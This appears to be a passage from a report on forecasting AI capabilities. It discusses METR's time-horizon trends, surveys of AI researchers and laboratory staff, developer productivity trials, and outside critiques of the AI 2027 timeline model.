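Scaling laws also assume that the large model's training will resemble the small models'. A new method can change the slope or the floor, and a curve fitted to old results cannot predict that change. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A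 trend fitted to the earlier period would have predicted only about half of the next year's gain.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed how uncertain that figure was. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Before publishing the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

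Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, also makes the fits inaccurate. If a model solves an intrusion exercise in 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. A curve fitted to single attempts would not capture this gain, because training compute has not changed. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can similarly raise its success rate.

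A model's score also depends on its tools. With simple tools from Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out growth in inference compute. A laboratory can reduce this problem by stating the number of attempts, the tools and the budget in its forecasting question, and by making separate forecasts for a small and a large budget.

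### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known trend in AI capabilities, and the AI 2027 scenario is among the forecasts that rely on such trends. METR gives models a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each model it then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

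Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for 12 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

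When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend this trend by multiplying a known horizon by 2^(days elapsed/doubling time). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The predicted horizon for a model released 346 days later is about 191 minutes, assuming a doubling time of 207 days.

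METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a shorter doubling time of 88.6 days for models released since 2024, which predicts a horizon of about 899 minutes over the same period. METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model released on that date, at 719 minutes, or almost 12 hours. The faster trend's prediction was too high by a factor of 1.25, while the slower trend's was too low by a factor of 3.8.

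But METR estimated the faster rate in January 2026, using models that included several released during those 346 days, so most of the apparent success comes from fitting a line to results that were already known. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The outcome includes this correction, but the prediction doesn't.

The result also depends heavily on a few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem several of them involve. Compared with this figure, the slower trend is too low by a factor of 2.3 and the faster one too high by a factor of 2.1, so neither is clearly more accurate.

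Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes the faster trend's prediction of 15 hours but not the slower trend's 3.2 hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was uncertain too. Starting from 106 minutes, the top of Sonnet's interval, the slower trend would predict 5.6 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

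Changing the tasks can change the trend even if the models stay the same. For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 108.9 days to 88.6. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old horizon of 56 minutes at the old rate would have predicted about 507 minutes for Opus 4.6 instead of 899.

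Long tasks are scarce, and their lengths are uncertain. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that leading models passed through in 2025. Chance results on a few tasks could therefore be mistaken for a change in the speed of progress.

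The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. METR also tested different curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A curve with the same steepness (*β*) for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating *β* separately for each model adds more noise than information.

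Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2024 includes models such as GPT-4o, whose horizon METR estimated at about 5 minutes, so the trend may be fast partly because horizons were rising through this easier range.

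Time horizons measured on other tasks grow at a similar rate but differ in level. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to unusual machine-learning problems, using human times estimated by language models. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure. Forecasters can probably be more confident that horizons are growing quickly than about which jobs a model with a given horizon can do.

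In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should make horizons above 16 hours easier to measure, but horizon forecasts from earlier in the year, such as the expert panel's, may now have to be scored on tasks that were added later.

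### Testing a trend on later data

A laboratory can test a trend method properly by freezing the data before it makes a forecast. On 1 January, for example, it would save all published scores, the tasks behind them and the code that fits the curve. It would write down a range for the best score on 1 July, along with which models count and what tools they may use. In July it would run the new models on the saved tasks, calculate their scores with the saved code and grade the forecast with a measure such as the CRPS. If better tasks had appeared by then, it could report results on those tasks separately.

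The laboratory should also score the no-change rule and a simple continuation of last year's rate. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings, so that predicting half the true value counts the same as predicting double. Against METR's figure of 719 minutes, the slower trend was off by 1.9 doublings and the faster one by 0.3. On the private tasks alone, they were off by 1.2 and 1.1 doublings respectively.

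A laboratory that can't wait can repeat the exercise on old data, as Pimpale and colleagues did with their groups of models, but whoever chooses the method already knows what happened. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 if in 2023 and 89 if in 2024, and someone looking back from 2026 can easily find a reason to prefer 2024. The laboratory should use one rule for choosing the starting year, apply it at every past date, and count all the results.

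Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts that could fail. In February 2025 they published predictions for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks, using release date and Elo. The table compares them with the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey and the outcomes at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
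| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the forecasts from the statistical method and the survey were almost the same and erred in the same directions, so averaging them would have helped very little. The statistical method assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%, which was unlikely because of the benchmark's faulty tests. The survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench, where the trend forecast relied on results obtained without much effort to get the best performance from the models.

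The researchers were more cautious in their ranges than in their central forecasts. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1, the human expert baseline, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that interval, but a range of almost eight years would be too wide to help a laboratory decide when to start building safeguards.

People who know the data well can also misjudge the pace of AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had joined METR looked back at the predictions for 2026 she had made on 14 January. By the following month, she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative".

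AI may improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its own staff give to AI. The length of the tasks that AI completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. These figures cover only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to delegate. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail. But a laboratory forecasting how much of its research AI will do next year should test its trend on a saved sample of that research, because a method that predicts benchmark scores well could still be wrong about how AI will perform on real research.

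## Surveys of researchers and laboratory staff

Forecasters can only extrapolate a trend if they have past measurements, and for many questions they have none. Nobody has measured how close AI is to doing every human job, and few companies have measured how much faster their engineers work with it. Organisations often instead ask AI researchers when they expect such milestones, and ask their own staff to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and people can be wrong even about work they have just finished.

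### Four surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It contacts people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences and, since 2023, in one journal. It asks them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, so an occupation can count as automatable even if no employer has automated it.

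| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. By then the answers were more than 18 months old, and they predate METR's first time horizons. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023, then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which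 left 1,580.

A response rate of 10% or 15% is a problem mainly if people with unusual views reply more often. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied 84% as often as the average and expected earlier dates, so their missing replies probably made the overall date slightly too late.

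More seriously, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Their staff may also hold different views from other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people from leading laboratories and universities. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that AI progress would become explosive, but 25 interviews are too few to show how large the difference is. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding or research for internal use. If they are right, published authors will know less and less about the most capable models.

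### How wording moves the dates

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged everyone's probabilities for every year. The average reached 50% in 2047, so the year they reported is not the date that the middle respondent gave.

They collected those pairs in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for occupations. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting:

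| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance that AI could do every task answered 20 years. Those who were asked how likely this was within a given number of years answered 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the even chance 17 years away (about 2040) for the first question and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. Their published date of 2047 combines the two. One possible reason for the difference is that asking about the next 40 years makes 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait.

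Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date much further, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after several others, including one in which respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automatable. Thinking of such a job first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

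Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Part of the change comes from using the median, and he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the pooled estimate zero.

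Pooling can't show which wording is closer to the truth, and either of the original dates could be closer to it than 2073. But it makes selective quotation harder. Adamczewski found seven papers that cited a date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the earlier one, for tasks. He also recommends reporting two points, such as the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%, and showing how widely people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

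A larger sample would not remove the effect of wording, because everyone who receives the same wording shares it.

The survey's long-range forecasts also seem to be more affected by the general mood than its forecasts of specific milestones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which fell on either side of ChatGPT's release, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. For 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or finding a security flaw, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a milestone already expected within ten years has less room to move. Even so, an organisation that sees a large change in a long-range forecast should check whether the same people have changed their minds about anything it could observe soon.

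### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People ought to find it easier to judge a task they have just finished than to make forecasts about 2047. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

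Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Forecasts by outside experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, and published early results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). AI now appeared to cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because some developers declined to join, or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understated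 AI's benefit.

The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI tools do now, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool helps them at all, at least when the tool is new. The second trial shows that the effect of AI tools is harder to measure once people dislike working without them.

### METR's pilot on faster AI research

Capability forecasts depend partly on how much AI speeds up its developers' work, because faster research could bring new capabilities sooner. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a large acceleration was. The experts had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress, and METR warns that they don't represent the field.

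In its main question, METR defined acceleration in terms of effective compute, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better methods halve the compute needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress three times as fast.

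| Median chance of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduces the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that such a test would settle most of their disagreement on this question. That holds only if AI passes. The two rows don't show how far apart the groups would be if it failed.

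The experts' figures are also puzzling. Suppose one expert held both median views and gave AI an even chance of beating humans at these projects. To reach 20% overall, she would have to give acceleration a 19.5% chance if AI failed, so the result would hardly change her forecast. Alternatively, she might already be almost certain that AI would succeed. The medians can also come from different people, so there may be no expert who held both views. Researchers can check by asking each person for three probabilities: that the condition holds, that the outcome occurs if it holds, and that the outcome occurs if it doesn't.

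Both groups thought they would learn little from an AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. A laboratory looking for a warning sign should therefore choose a result that its forecasters don't yet expect.

The groups disagreed much more about consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' figures but did not close the gap. In their written reasons, the experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that. So part of the disagreement may be about what the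 question meant, despite METR's careful definition. The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could change the medians considerably.

### Staff surveys in system cards

Some developers survey their own staff about a model before releasing it and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

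Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher (a later section covers such thresholds). Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied heavily on the judgment of the staff it surveyed to conclude that the model could not fully automate that work.

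Sixteen people is a small sample for that purpose. If one in six of the company's researchers would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 16 who all said no. The employees also share tools, habits and information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent judges. However, they had used the model on real research, which no benchmark reproduces well, and people who try to delegate a week of ambiguous work to a model will probably notice if it can't manage it.

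The productivity figures are less trustworthy. A 100% rise means doing the same work in half the time. In METR's first trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their work would take about 74% of the original time, a productivity rise of 34%. The error may differ with a newer model and different users, but the calculation shows how much it could change the estimate.

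"Productivity" is ambiguous too. If an engineer spends half her week writing code and the model doubles her coding speed, she might report a productivity gain of 100%. But her whole week's work would now take three quarters of a week, so her overall output per week would rise by only 33%. And finishing experiments faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount if the team then has to wait for computing power.

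### Designing a better staff survey

A laboratory can use AI Impacts' method to test how question wording affects its own staff's forecasts. It could ask a random half for the chance that a model will pass the cyber test within a year, and the other half for the date by which the chance of a pass will reach 10%. If the median answers are 6% and eight months from now, they fall on opposite sides of the threshold for building safeguards in the earlier example. This disagreement, which a single wording would have hidden, would show that the laboratory can't base the decision on the survey alone.

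Answers should be anonymous, especially when a "yes" could delay a launch or when employees own shares in the company. In a group of 16, a manager may recognise someone from their job and a single comment, so it is safer for an outside body to collect the replies. That body can also ask people to clarify their answers without revealing their identities to the company. It should question both those who said yes and those who said no, because checking only the alarming answers can make the result more reassuring but not more alarming.

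Questions about recent work leave less room for guessing. A survey can ask staff which tasks they gave the model last week, how many results they threw away and how long the corrections took, rather than whether the model could replace a junior colleague. Computer logs can confirm some of the answers. Grace and colleagues did something similar over a longer period when they asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 forecast for every occupation. This gives some reason to suspect that the occupation question produces dates that are too late, though the 19-year estimate may also be wrong.

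The laboratory can then measure a random subsample of staff as METR did. Each person lists upcoming tasks before learning which ones allow AI, and the laboratory records every task that someone withdraws. Comparing these people's estimates with their measured times shows how far to correct everyone else's estimates. The check needs to be fairly large, because METR's 246 tasks gave a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. With 100 similar tasks the margin would be about 29 points, too wide to distinguish a moderate speed-up from none. A laboratory that can't spare the time for several hundred tasks could repeat a small check each quarter and combine the results, provided it records which model people were using.

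## A published timeline model under outside critique

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. The group also released a timeline model with its code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. Controlled trials of red-teaming a forecast are hard to find, so this case is useful evidence of what outside critics can achieve.

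On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains that the scenario's dates matched project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began and did not come from the finished model.

### How the April 2025 model worked

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The definition also requires that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe, government action or voluntary pause slows AI development.

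The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons. With Lifland's central estimates, it works like this:

1. The starting point is 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time.
2. The target is 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. Lifland thought a horizon of about six months on real work would be enough, but set a much higher bar for METR's tasks. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings.
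3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more.
4. Making the system cheap and fast enough adds 4 months.
5. AI speeds up its own development, which shortens the total. The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress, which it counts as half of all progress, by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end.
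6. Companies have better models than they release, so the model subtracts 1.2 months.

If each doubling takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 months. The two main cases then come out as follows:

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Months to reach the target | 73 | 37 |
| With 4 months for cost and speed | 77 | 41 |
| After AI speeds up research | 40 | 21 |
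| Less 1.2 months for unreleased models | 39 | 20 |
| Date, counting from March 2025 | June 2028 | November 2026 |

The real model repeated this calculation thousands of times, drawing values at random from wide ranges. Lifland's range for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years. His median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. The forecasters estimated these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

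| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

After allowing for AI's help with research, this method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside the model, which moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's reasons for its extra year, including possible government intervention and possible setbacks or other priorities at laboratories.

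*Comments on AI 2027* argues that this method has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The "anything else" row allows for such gaps, but nobody has data on how large its figure should be, and FutureSearch's is almost three times Lifland's.

### Assumptions about growth

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, published a long critique of the model. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high quality. Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered in a comment, and a detailed *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* followed in December.

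One of titotal's main objections was that the forecast depended more on the assumed growth than on the data. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value. If AI's horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's target. Those would add 13 years at a constant doubling time, but only 8 months with shrinking doublings.

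The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years. This addresses the nanosecond example, but the 45-month limit still depends on two judgments, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a 5% reduction instead, reaching the target would take 51 months rather than 37.

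They also defended the idea that growth will speed up. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate can never produce. They added that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, whereas very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. They conceded that their thinking in April had been underdeveloped, but concluded that 45% had been too low.

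These arguments give reasons to expect faster growth eventually, but they don't show that it had begun at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. He acknowledged that, by this intuition, the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, but kept it for the next model because he found no better curve that was as simple.

### Running the model backwards

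titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it did so badly. With the April code, going back by a quarter of the distance to the superhuman coder gives a research multiplier of 0.66. That would mean AI tools had once slowed algorithmic progress by a third, which contradicted the forecasters' own view that AI had helped slightly.

The cause was a bug in how the code calculated the multiplier. Lifland had meant to make the gain from AI grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5 and then add 1 to get the multiplier, but the code made the whole multiplier grow from 1.1 to 8.5. As a result, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder was 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median from the time-horizon method 9 months later.

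After the correction, the shrinking-doublings curve fitted the past horizons much better. The forecasters called this partly luck, since they had never tested the model on past data before publishing it, and admitted that such a test would have revealed the bug. They also cautioned against relying too heavily on these tests, because the past horizons are few and noisy. Titotal showed that a good fit is weak support for a forecast by drawing several curves that fitted the same data but led to very different dates. But a multiplier below 1 was a clear sign of a mistake, and any organisation with a timeline model can check for this in an afternoon.

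### A graph that did not come from the model

The project had publicised a graph of rising time horizons that many readers took for the model's forecast. titotal pointed out that the model had not produced it. The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Lifland had meant to replace the graph with a result from the simulations but ran out of time.

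The forecasters agreed that they should have used a real result or labelled the graph clearly, and they published a revised version. They later found that the graph also had a bug, which made it rise too fast in 2025. They argued that the bug had made their case look weaker than it was, because new METR results that only matched the graph were above the model's central path. That may be true of the speed of growth, but they acknowledged that those results were weak evidence of whether growth was accelerating.

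titotal also complained that the RE-Bench part was largely for show. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores that reached the level of the best humans in 2026, but the simulations used dates they had chosen by judgment. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They replied that they had disclosed these ranges and had good reason to adjust the curve, but they clarified the text. They basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and left it out of the next model.

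They rejected the criticism that the model had too many parts for so little data. They argued that leaving out a factor such as AI's help with research would only force them to adjust for it by intuition, in a way readers could not inspect. They also disagreed that people should avoid basing important decisions on such a model. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and the modellers thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, by an outside reader, praises titotal's technical work but also finds the broader conclusions too confident.

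This defence is strongest for people who would otherwise ignore the question. It is weaker when the alternative is a simpler model, such as a constant doubling time with a wide range, which also gives a forecast and has fewer parts where a bug could go unnoticed. The forecasters added a disclaimer that the April forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Later models and dates

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes in May 2025. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the time-horizon method's median 13 months later. With Lifland's estimates, that median went from August 2027 to February 2029 after the May changes, and then to November 2029 after the forecasters fixed the bug that titotal exposed. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each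 critic $500.

At the end of December 2025 the project replaced the model. The new one forecasts a somewhat easier milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier, partly because METR had revised its time horizons. According to the news site AI Productivity (2026), Lifland's moved by a similar amount:

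| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, all factors considered | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the early 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| After the early 2026 update | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The two men's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in summer 2026, when the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version of this method, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in 2026, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

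The result depends heavily on uplift, which is hard to measure. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give 44 months. The evidence for fast growth comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they are not directly comparable. Developers can also badly misjudge their own speed, as METR's trial showed. Kokotajlo allowed for some of these problems by using a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

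All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his figures for it. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

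Better modelling has not narrowed the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for AI that outperforms top experts. When a reader noted in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the gap had not shrunk, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Grading the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project also grades AI 2027 by comparing its predictions with events. It first graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In summer 2026 it revised this estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, developments that take 12 months in the scenario take 16 in reality.

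Kokotajlo stretches the scenario's remaining dates by the same factor. A pace of 75% puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% puts it in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario originally had the automated coder arriving about 20 months after publication, so the first grade of 65% would put it in late 2027.

The project changed its list of predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and began to estimate the uplift from public and internal models separately. Uplift was one of the slower measures to progress, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began.

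The biggest miss was on public concern about AI, where the project's chosen survey showed no increase. In the comments on the update, a project member suggested that the project perhaps should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair argument for a forecast of capabilities, but omitting the measure would also have raised the grade. The forecasters would be more convincing if they had fixed the measures and their weights in April 2025 and asked someone else to do the grading.

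### Reviews of earlier models

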